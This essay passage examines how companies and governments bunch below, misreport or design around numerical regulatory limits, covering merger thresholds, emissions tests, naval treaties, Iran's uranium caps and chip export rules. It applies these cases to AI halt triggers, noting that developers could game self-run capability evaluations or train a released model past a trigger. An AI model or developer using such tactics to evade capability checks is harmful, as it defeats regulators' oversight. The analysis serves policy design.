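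Counting only the firms close to the threshold would miss most of this. The usual bunching method assumes that counts further from the threshold are normal, but in Finland the counts further above it were about 18% too low. The spike included only firms that were currently near the threshold and holding back, not the larger firms that never came to exist.

Jysmä and colleagues used the abolition to check their account. Using only data from 2005 to 2007, they worked out how firms would be distributed without the threshold. The actual distribution in 2011 to 2013, after the abolition, closely matched their prediction. No such test has been possible for France's 50-employee rules, though Garicano and colleagues found a similar shortfall of larger firms there.

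Jysmä and colleagues also estimate that the threshold reduced employment, capital and value added among affected firms by about 10%. A standard before-and-after comparison of firms on either side of the line shows almost no effect. This is because firms that had stayed below the line to avoid the rule moved above it after the rule ended. They were smaller than the firms already there, so they lowered the group's average and hid its growth.

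Misreporting does not seem to explain the Finnish result. Outside auditors check the accounts of almost all of these firms, and depreciation in those accounts shows much the same pattern as depreciation in the firms' tax returns. The researchers also found little sign that firms had rented equipment instead of buying it, or had split up.

If the same thing happened in AI, models' scores just below a halt trigger would be a poor measure of how much development the trigger had prevented. A developer that held back one model might start work on the next from a weaker position, but only if holding back slowed its research as a whole. Anthropic's training delay apparently did not do that.

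### What merger authorities stop seeing

The US merger threshold determines which planned mergers the antitrust authorities are told about, whereas the earlier thresholds determine who pays a tax or takes on a duty. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the authorities of a planned merger above a certain value and to wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. Before the Act, rivals often merged quietly and combined their operations before anyone could object. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) recounts that the government spent 17 years challenging one such merger, between El Paso Natural Gas and its only potential rival, in a case that went to the Supreme Court seven times.

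The act does not exempt small mergers from antitrust law, so the authorities may challenge a merger of any size if they find out about it.

In February 2001 an amendment raised the main threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers that the amendment exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group he separated mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm competition, from other mergers. The table gives yearly averages from Wollmann's online appendix (2018), and its last row is investigations divided by mergers.

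| Yearly average | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Still reportable, 1994–2000 | Still reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

The figures for investigations of newly exempt mergers are partly an estimate. Wollmann knew how many unreported mergers the Department of Justice had investigated but not how many the Federal Trade Commission had, so he doubled the department's number. Even if this estimate is far off, the drop is too large to be explained by measurement error.

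Each year, the newly exempt deals included about 324 more mergers between competitors than would be expected from the other groups. The figure fell to 235 when Wollmann left out deals above $150 million, and to 241 when he left out the software industry. He attributes essentially all of the rise to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. Most rivals won't propose a merger they expect the authorities to block, so the threat of review prevents far more mergers than the authorities challenge.

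Small deals outnumber large ones every year, which would put many deals below any threshold but can't explain a change in 2001. The total number of newly exempt mergers fell after the amendment, as the merger boom of the late 1990s ended. Investigations per newly exempt merger fell by about nine-tenths, while the rate for larger deals hardly moved. A general boom in small deals should have increased mergers between competitors and other mergers alike, but Wollmann found that the two diverged.

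Stapp accepts that the higher threshold increased mergers but argues that some of the increase could have come from harmless deals becoming less expensive and less uncertain for companies. Savings on paperwork would apply to all small mergers, so they don't easily explain a rise concentrated among competitors. Less fear of a mistaken challenge might explain it, since that fear mainly affects competitors. Stapp also points out that Wollmann identified competitors by broad industry codes, which often cover far more than one market, and did not show that consumers were worse off.

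Wollmann's later study of dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, largely answers the last two points, at least for one industry. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they choose clinics near home, which lets researchers identify local markets. Companies bought about 4,000 clinics between 1996 and 2017 and had to report only about half of these purchases. Where a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the authorities made the buyer sell the clinic in up to nearly 90% of cases. For exempt purchases, the rate was close to zero, even when the buyer gained a monopoly.

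After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every purchase would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the authorities $10 million. The estimate excludes companies' own reporting costs.

Companies have also become less willing to reveal what they paid. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023) finds that about 60% of some 123,000 US mergers had no published price. After 2001, the number of mergers without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative to those with one. Law firms warn clients that publishing the terms of an exempt merger might alert the authorities, who would already know the terms of a reported one.

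Wollmann inferred some of the hidden prices from company accounts. For example, if a company spent $60 million in cash on two acquisitions in a year and published a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between about $10 million and $100 million, and most of these deals would have required notification under the original thresholds. Earlier research on the 2001 change left out every merger without a price, so it missed more than half of the business activity involved.

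The same problem can arise with laws that require AI developers to report only models above a certain size. A regulator that uses those reports to see whether developers are approaching a halt trigger would know least about the models that developers had kept just below the reporting threshold.

### Deals priced just below the line

Mergers could have risen after 2001 simply because companies went ahead with small deals they would previously have avoided, without anyone manipulating a price. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked for manipulation directly and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification thresholds. The expected number already accounts for small deals being common, so that cannot explain the excess.

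However, a preference for round numbers could explain a cluster of deals at $50 million. Wollmann's appendix lists 293 deals at exactly that price, compared with 5 to 10 in each of the nearby price bands he checked. There were also 200 deals at $45 million and 142 at $55 million, where no threshold applied. The cluster at $50 million is therefore weak evidence of avoidance. Later years allow a better test because the threshold has risen with national income since 2005. It was about $53 million that year, so a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain a cluster of deals near it.

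Deals just below the threshold offer further evidence, because they tended to involve private companies and contract terms that leave room to state a lower price. The abstract of *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* mentions payments that depend on later results and extra pay for the target's managers, such as jobs after the takeover. The law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. But the value of a payment tied to future results is unknown at signing, so it is hard to prove that a low estimate is dishonest.

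After these deals, share prices, profit margins and product prices rose for both the buyers and their competitors. If the mergers had only made the buyers more efficient, their competitors would normally have suffered, so weaker competition is a better explanation.

Some firms may buy a company to shut down its product. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed drug projects after takeovers and compared those that overlapped with the buyer's existing products with those that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects, especially when they faced little competition. The paper estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were meant to eliminate a potential rival, and that such deals were disproportionately common just below the notification threshold.

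The merger threshold is poorly suited to catching these deals because it is based on a company's price, not on what its product might have become. An unfinished drug has no sales and can be cheap to buy. A higher threshold may also apply when a target's assets are mainly patents and other intellectual property that does not appear on its balance sheet. In 2022 that threshold was $404 million, four times the ordinary one.

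## Emissions rules and what they leave unmeasured

Many rules, like the US merger threshold, miss part of what matters for their purpose because regulators can only count what they can measure at a reasonable cost. Emissions rules are useful for studying this gap because researchers can often measure pollution or fuel use themselves and compare the results with the official figures.

### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

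*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) sets out the standard theory of what people do when only part of their work is measured and rewarded. In one example, teachers paid according to test scores would work harder on the basic skills tested, but they might neglect their students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

Suppose a teacher spends *x* hours a week on tested skills and *y* hours on untested ones. She values every hour of teaching at 6, and the school adds a bonus of *b* for each hour on tested skills. Her effort costs her ½*x*² + ½*y*² + *cxy*. She adds hours to each task until one more would cost her as much as it brings in, so

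*x* + *cy* = 6 + *b* and *y* + *cx* = 6.

The number *c* describes how the tasks affect each other. If *c* is positive, an hour on one task makes the other more tiring, so the tasks compete for effort. If it is negative, work on one task makes the other easier. The table shows her hours for *c* = ½ and *c* = −½.

| Bonus per tested hour | Competing tasks: tested hours | Competing tasks: untested hours | Helping tasks: tested hours | Helping tasks: untested hours |
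|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (a penalty) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 14 |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of 3 doubles the tested hours and halves the untested ones. Each extra tested hour displaces half an untested hour. If an untested hour does students three times as much good as a tested one, each extra tested hour gains the school 1 and loses it 1.5, so the school would do better to pay no bonus, however accurate the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best bonus is proportional to *B*₁ − *kB*₂, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. When the tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

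A halt trigger is more like the penalty in the top row, because it penalizes a developer for measured ability. If the tasks compete, the penalty raises unmeasured effort from 4 hours to 6, which is the second prediction about AI developers. If they help each other, unmeasured effort falls from 12 hours to 10. The prediction therefore depends partly on how much progress in one AI capability improves others.

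### Shifting, falsifying and recategorizing

Studies of emissions rules tend to mix three responses. A factory shifts activity by saving its dirtiest work for a day when the monitor is off. An official falsifies a reading by writing down a lower figure, much as some French employers underreported their headcounts. A carmaker recategorizes a car by adding weight so that it qualifies for a looser standard.

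An inspector can detect a false reading by taking a second one, and shifting by measuring at other times. With recategorizing, there is no violation to detect, because the product has changed and complies with the rule as written.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US Clean Air Act requires every county to keep particle pollution below national limits. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Running a monitor every day costs about $41,000 a year, and running it every sixth day costs about $21,000, so many sites use the cheaper schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the monitoring dates before each year begins.

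*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013, and found it was 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. The gap did not appear at sites with daily monitors, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that stopped monitoring, the gap closed afterward. Weather does not follow a six-day calendar, so it is hard to see what besides the monitoring schedule could have caused this pattern.

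The gap between monitored and unmonitored days exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month was above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. Factories don't usually see last month's readings, but local governments do. Local governments can also issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so warnings can't be the whole explanation. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products plants, which typically use only about 60% of their capacity and can easily reschedule work.

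If those plants had moved production to unmonitored days, pollution on those days should have fallen once a monitor closed. Zou found little change on those days and a rise on the days when the monitor used to run. This suggests that polluters cut pollution on monitored days without adding to it on other days. But the data probably could not detect a shift in production, because work moved from one day and spread over the other five would raise pollution on each of them by only about 0.3%.

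Because the monitors sample the cleanest day in six, their averages understate pollution by about 1.3%. This is slightly less than one year's improvement, since pollution around monitoring sites fell by an average of 1.5% a year over the period. Zou does not estimate the total benefit of the particle limits. The understatement could matter more than its average size suggests, because in a county close to the limit, a difference of 7% on monitored days might decide whether stricter rules apply.

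More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a local government can switch a monitor off when it expects bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether shutdowns at more than 1,300 US monitors coincided with local pollution alerts. They found clusters of monitors with suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

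### Readings just below China's cutoff

In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index, and the government counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if the index was no higher than 100. These days affected local officials' chances of promotion. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitors scored 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. In between, it scored

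20 × (*p* − 30) / 55,

where *p* is the percentage of blue-sky days. TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* reported that Chengdu had 52 days just under the cutoff in 2007 and none just over it.

A cluster of days below the cutoff could reflect real cuts, since a mayor who expects a bad reading can close factories for the day. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, used the shape of the data to tell real cuts from false reports. A city can lower its pollution, but wind and other chance events still affect the final level. Real cuts should therefore produce a rounded hump below the cutoff, with the number of days declining smoothly across it. A sudden drop exactly at the cutoff suggests false reports, because an official can easily change a figure but no city can control its air that precisely.

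Ghanem and Zhang used confidential records of pollutant concentrations, because the formula for the public index can create a jump at the cutoff. In about half of the cities, they found a sudden drop at the cutoff for PM10, the coarse particles responsible for most days that missed the target. In a 2013 draft, the number was 61 of 111 cities, when only five or six would be expected by chance. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted, showed no such pattern. Suspicious readings were more common on days with good visibility, when a false figure would be harder to notice.

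This is good but indirect evidence of falsified readings, and the test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. Some officials may have lowered their averages without inventing any numbers. A daily average for particles required only 12 hours of valid measurements, so a city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false, or about 208 days from 2001 to 2010. That is about 21 extra days a year, which would be worth about 2 of the 20 points under the scoring formula. Most of the reported blue-sky days were therefore probably genuine, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them the policy caused.

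China later introduced automatic monitoring, which improved the data according to *E vs G*, a study of how polluting firms responded. But it still matters who controls the equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found a clear drop in air pollution around the time Chinese cities signed contracts with the companies that ran their monitoring stations, so some cities may have been buying better readings.

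### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel economy standards loosen in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standard for cars sold from 2001 to 2008, a car weighing 1,510 kg had a target of 13 km per liter, while the target for one weighing 1,520 kg was 10.5. Each carmaker had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so a few extra kilograms on one model could make compliance easier for the whole company.

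*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) found 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kg as expected without the step. It estimates that carmakers added an average of 110 kg to about 10% of models across the market. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps.

The mechanism is clearer here than in the air-quality studies because Ito and Sallee could follow individual models through a redesign. In 2009 the government also began subsidizing cars that met the new standard early. Most ordinary cars that qualified by 2012 had become heavier and more fuel-efficient. For Japan's very small "kei" cars, the requirement hardly varied with weight, and most of those that qualified had become more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter.

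The added weight undermined the standard's purpose, because heavier cars use more fuel. It also made the roads more dangerous for pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee put the safety cost at about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. The figure is rough because it combines their estimate of the added weight with separate research on fatal crashes and the value of a life.

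To compare this distortion with the benefits of the rule, Ito and Sallee simulated a version in which every car had to meet the standard for its weight. Fuel economy improved by about 10%, at a cost of $1,843 per car. About 30% of that cost came from added weight, before counting any deaths. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that the weight-based system cost twice as much as a single standard for all cars would have, provided that companies could trade credits. Trading lets a company that beats the standard sell its surplus to one that misses it. Without trading, the single standard would have been less efficient than the weight-based system.

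Among the emissions cases, Japan's comes closest to the most worrying form of the second prediction. Japanese carmakers legally increased a danger that the fuel standard did not measure. In the American and Chinese studies, the rules achieved less than the official figures suggested, but there is little sign that they made anything worse.

### Laboratory and road fuel use in Europe

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel consumption. The European Union then announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's fleet, and many countries tied car taxes to the same ratings. The ratings came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Carmakers paid outside companies to run the tests.

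Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared these ratings with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. For cars built before 2007, road consumption exceeded the rating by a small and fairly stable margin. For 2014 models the margin averaged more than 50%, so a car rated at 5 liters per 100 km would use over 7.5. Most of these drivers had little reason to save fuel because their employers paid for it, but that was also true before 2007, so it doesn't easily explain the increase.

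Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the improvement in ratings since the policies began was false. If a car's official fuel consumption fell by 2 liters per 100 km, its real consumption fell by only about 0.7. Across Europe, the missing emissions reductions were worth about $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming each ton of carbon does $40 of damage. Car buyers may still have benefited, because gaming the test cost carmakers less than honest compliance, which kept prices down.

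The fuel records show the size of the gap but not how each company produced it. According to press and industry accounts, carmakers taped over seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and over-inflated the tires of test cars. These tricks come close to falsifying a reading, since customers didn't receive the car that was tested. Carmakers could also tune an engine to the test's known series of speeds, a real design change that helps drivers much less on the road. Volkswagen went further, with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

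European carmakers had a strong motive to game the emissions test, because they would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per vehicle if they had left their cars unchanged. They could also do it easily, because they knew the test in detail and prepared the cars for it themselves. American counties have far less control over their air, and only those near the limit have much reason to interfere. An AI developer that runs its own capability evaluations is more like the carmakers.

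## Treaty limits on warships and enriched uranium

French employers, American factories and Chinese mayors all answer to a national government. An international halt on AI development would also bind governments, which can withdraw from treaties. Two agreements show how states behave under numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships. A 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers capped Iran's enrichment of uranium, which can fuel a power station or a nuclear weapon.

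### Ceilings for battleships, a cap for each cruiser

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning large numbers of new capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns. The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of capital ships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one until November 1931.

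Cruisers were smaller and faster, and they scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant ships. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. The United States had proposed limiting total cruiser tonnage too. Britain and France refused, and the British suggested the cap on individual ships instead, partly to keep their new Hawkins class, which displaced just under 10,000 tons.

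The treaty defined any warship that exceeded these limits on size or armament, except an aircraft carrier, as a capital ship. Even a cruiser of 10,001 tons would therefore have fallen under the ban on new battleships.

Most light cruisers of the First World War displaced 5,000 tons or less and carried guns of up to 6 inches. Under the treaty, navies built ships about twice that size.

| Class | Navy | Ships | Main guns per ship | Standard displacement (tons) |
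|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensacola | United States | 2 | Ten 8-inch | 9,100 |
| County | British Empire | 13 | Eight 8-inch | About 10,000 |
| Myōkō | Japan | 4 | Ten 8-inch | About 11,250 |
| Zara | Italy | 4 | Eight 8-inch | 11,326 to 11,712 |

There were too few navies to estimate excess mass, so the design of their ships is better evidence. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argues that the war had given European navies no reason to want a treaty cruiser, which was too slow to catch many light cruisers and too weak to fight a battleship. Navies wanted it because it was among "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because their rivals had it. By 1931 there were about 70.

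The American navy is a partial exception because it would probably have built similar cruisers without the treaty. It had few overseas bases, so it needed long-range ships, and its planners had been designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns for two years before the conference. The cap may have kept cruisers smaller than they would otherwise have been, since armored cruisers, an earlier type, had grown to about 15,000 tons before navies abandoned them.

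### Overweight ships and official figures

The Japanese and Italian ships in the table broke the treaty, though both governments declared that they complied. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Japan's original design for the Myōkō class was right at the limit. The naval staff then added torpedo tubes and living quarters, knowing that the extra 500 metric tons would take the ships over the limit. The first ship finished, *Nachi*, was nearly 1,000 metric tons heavier than the revised plan. The breach was therefore partly deliberate and partly because ships often end up overweight, which the design had left no room for.

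The treaty did not provide for inspections, and during the Second World War an American identification sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class*, still listed the ships at the false figure of 10,000 tons.

Navies also found legal ways to carry more weight. The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, which excluded fuel and spare water for the boilers. Britain's Nelson-class battleships had water-filled compartments to absorb torpedo blasts, and because the boilers could use that water, it did not count. Existing ships kept the tonnage their own navies had assigned them. The treaty listed Britain's capital ships at 580,450 tons, but *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) recounts that in 1927 the British revealed a total of about 604,000 tons in standard displacement.

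### The race in cruisers

By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of the new heavy cruisers, and Japan had eight built, under construction or planned. Congress had authorized eight, but the United States had begun only two. The three countries met in Geneva that summer to extend the limits to cruisers and smaller ships. The Americans proposed limiting themselves and Britain to at most 300,000 tons of cruisers each. Britain, with long trade routes to patrol, wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, which Braisted puts at about 600,000 tons. It also wanted most of them to be small, which did not suit the Americans. The talks failed, and by February 1929 the United States had 23 heavy cruisers built, under construction or authorized.

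The London treaty of 1930 finally limited total cruiser tonnage for these three countries. It also separated heavy cruisers from light ones, whose guns could not exceed 6.1 inches. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the heavy-cruiser limits as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. The American limit allowed 18 ships of 10,000 tons, five fewer than the 23 planned. Britain received more light-cruiser tonnage in return.

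Japan then got around the new limit by building the Mogami class as light cruisers, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, while planning from the start to replace these with ten 8-inch guns, which it later did. The ships also displaced over 12,000 tons, against a declared 10,000. An AI developer could similarly release a model that stays below a halt trigger until it receives a short additional round of training.

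### Whether the treaty still saved money

*Treaty Cruisers* criticizes the 1922 limits for increasing naval spending "all along the line". The new cruisers forced changes in other ships. For instance, destroyers grew larger and faster, and aircraft carriers needed heavier guns or stronger escorts.

But this leaves out most of what the treaty prevented. Before the conference, the American navy's advisory board wanted battle fleets of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. The treaty set ceilings at little more than half those figures. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. The treaty ended a naval race that Weapons and Warfare describes as financially unsustainable.

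A rough comparison of tonnage supports the treaty's defenders. The American ceiling was 475,000 tons below what the board had wanted, while the 23 heavy cruisers came to at most 230,000 tons. Even if the treaty had caused all of them to be built, the United States would have ended up with less warship tonnage than under the board's plan. The true reduction was smaller than this suggests, because Congress had already shown that it did not want to pay for a very large fleet. Still, no country could easily have stopped alone. *Treaty Cruisers* itself notes that Britain lacked the money to continue the race but could not safely stop if others went on.

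The shift to cruisers was tolerable partly because a cruiser is much less powerful than a battleship. If a halt trigger led AI developers to turn to abilities it didn't measure, those abilities might be no less dangerous than the measured ones.

### Uranium limits and breakout time

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form of the element that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically use fuel below 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, Iran could have 6,104 centrifuges installed, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium for the first ten years.

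Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 3.67%. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. So does 27 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, 5 kg at 20%, 1.7 kg at 60%, or 1.1 kg at 90%. By 3.67%, the centrifuges have removed about four-fifths of the unwanted material. A limit on the enrichment level alone would therefore have left Iran closer to a weapon than the percentages suggest.

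The negotiators used a single measure, breakout time, to decide how the limits should fit together. This is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. In simplified form,

breakout time = enrichment work still needed / enrichment work done per year.

A larger stock or a higher level of enrichment reduces the work still needed, and more centrifuges increase the work done per year. Negotiators could therefore allow more of one if they allowed less of another.

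Before the negotiations, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to an Arms Control Association (2021) fact sheet. The deal raised it to at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, wrote that a year was meant to give other countries time to respond if Iran moved to build a weapon (cited in Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). Iran had to comply with limits that inspectors could check, and those limits produced the one-year breakout time, which the deal does not explicitly require.

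### How close Iran stayed to the limits

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit Iran's two enrichment plants daily on request, and electronic monitors recorded enrichment between visits. The table below uses the agency's figures. Those for 2018 and 2019 come mostly from its 2018 and 2019 reports, both titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The other figures appeared in a 2016 IAEA report, material from the U.S. Institute of Peace, Tasnim's *IAEA Says Iran Not Exceeded Permitted Level of Heavy Water*, Murphy's *Iran Honoring Nuclear Deal but Nearing Heavy-water Limit Again* (2017), and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA*.

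| Date | Enriched uranium (limit 202.8 kg) | Heavy water (limit 130 metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | – | 130.9 |
| November 2016 | – | 130.1 |
| February 2017 | 101.7 | Under 130 |
| May 2017 | 79.8 | 128.2 |
| February 2018 | 109.5 | 117.9 |
| May 2018 | 123.9 | 120.3 |
| May 2019 | 174.1 | 125.2 |

Iran reached two of the nuclear deal's limits but stayed well below a third. It used its full allowance of 5,060 enriching centrifuges and enriched uranium up to the permitted 3.67%. Until the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, Iran's recorded stock of enriched uranium was between about 40% and 61% of the limit.

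Iran twice went slightly over the deal's limit on heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country make plutonium for weapons. The first excess was 0.9 metric tons, or about 16 days' production at the Iranian plant's full capacity. Newshub's *Iran 'briefly overstepped nuclear limit'* (2016) described the limit as "soft", because the deal required Iran to export whatever exceeded its needs and only estimated those needs at 130 metric tons. An American official played down the first excess and said that Iran had hidden nothing. After the second, however, the IAEA's head warned that such situations should not recur, as JURIST's *IAEA* (2016) reported.

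The difference may reflect the consequences of exceeding each limit. Exceeding the uranium limit would have been a serious breach, so Iran had reason to leave room for error. Going slightly over the heavy water limit led to brief embarrassment and a shipment abroad. If AI developers behaved the same way, they would leave a wider margin below a trigger that halted their work than below one that regulators treated as approximate.

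### After the United States withdrew

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after President Trump announced the American withdrawal, but its uranium stock rose to 86% of the maximum. In May 2019 it said it would stop observing some of its commitments, and from July inspectors found it exceeding the limits. Its breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, to as little as one week by March 2022.

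Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and further strikes followed in February 2026. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and has not been able to inspect the bombed sites since. It estimates that Iran's stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble, and the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

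American officials said that if Iran had returned to the deal, its breakout time would have lengthened but stayed below the original one year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Iran would have kept that knowledge even if it had shipped its uranium abroad.

### Choosing a limit by tolerance or by time

The cruiser cap agreed at Washington reflected what the main navies would accept. It suited ships that Britain already had and that the United States and Japan wanted. The negotiators did not base it on the damage that an unlimited number of such cruisers could do, so a navy could comply fully while the danger to its rivals grew.

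The Iran negotiators set the deal's limits by working backward from the amount of material needed for one weapon. They assumed that Iran might use its full allowance of everything at once. Bunching at the limits therefore did not defeat the deal's purpose, because even at every limit Iran would still have been about a year away from having enough material. Some researchers have since suggested using this lead time, known as breakout time, for AI.

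The naval treaty had no inspections, so inspections may explain Iran's better record as much as the choice of limits does. The estimate of breakout time assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American officials had long thought a secret plant more likely. It also left out the work of turning the uranium into a weapon, which could have taken another year but could have been done while the uranium was being produced.

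A margin measured in time also shrinks as technology improves. Ivanov estimates that language models of equal perplexity become more capable each year, which suggests that the margin would shrink quickly in AI. If regulators set a limit that leaves developers a year away from a dangerous model, the same limit might leave them only a few months away two years later.

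## AI chips designed to fit under export limits

The United States has already had to redraw one numerical limit on AI several times. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the chips that companies use to train AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, has repeatedly made new versions that fall just outside the restrictions. There are too few of these versions to estimate excess mass. But the government publishes the formulas for its limits, and in most cases we can compare the version with a faster one of the same chip to see what Nvidia gave up to comply.

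### What the 2022 rule measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in 2022. The rule required a license to send a chip to China if the chip reached both of two limits, and the bureau expected to refuse most applications.

One limit was on processing, which the rule measured as

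bits per operation × trillions of operations per second.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers exactly reaches the first limit, which was 4,800 (300 × 16). The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that each do part of the calculation and constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle.

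Both limits closely matched the A100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020. Nvidia's datasheet lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 4,992 on the rule's measure, and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by lowering whichever figure mattered less to its customers.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia made the A800 by lowering the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s. Its datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 implies a processing figure of about 4,990, practically the same as the A100's. The datasheet's headline figure is twice as high because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, which the rule does not count. Memory speed was also almost unchanged.

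According to 3DTested's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, Nvidia had stood to lose $400 million in one quarter. A spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second assurance was necessary because the rule also covered chips that could reach the limit after reprogramming.

Nvidia similarly modified the H100, the A100's much faster successor, to make the H800. It cut the link speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s but left the processing performance at about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

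Neither chip went right up to the limit on link speed. The rule counted the combined speed of all a chip's connections. For the A800, this included a 64 GB/s connection to the rest of the computer, which brought the total to about 464 GB/s. Nvidia could probably have kept slightly faster links.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s to train a language model that performed about as well as leading American models of the time, such as GPT-4o, on the benchmarks in its technical report. DeepSeek released the model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. According to the report, training on 2,048 H800s took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

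To work around slow communication, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate while data was in transit, and they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to handle the traffic. Nvidia's cut to link speed accounts for only part of that share. Much of the traffic ran between machines, over network connections that the cut did not affect, and chips with faster links would also have needed some of those units.

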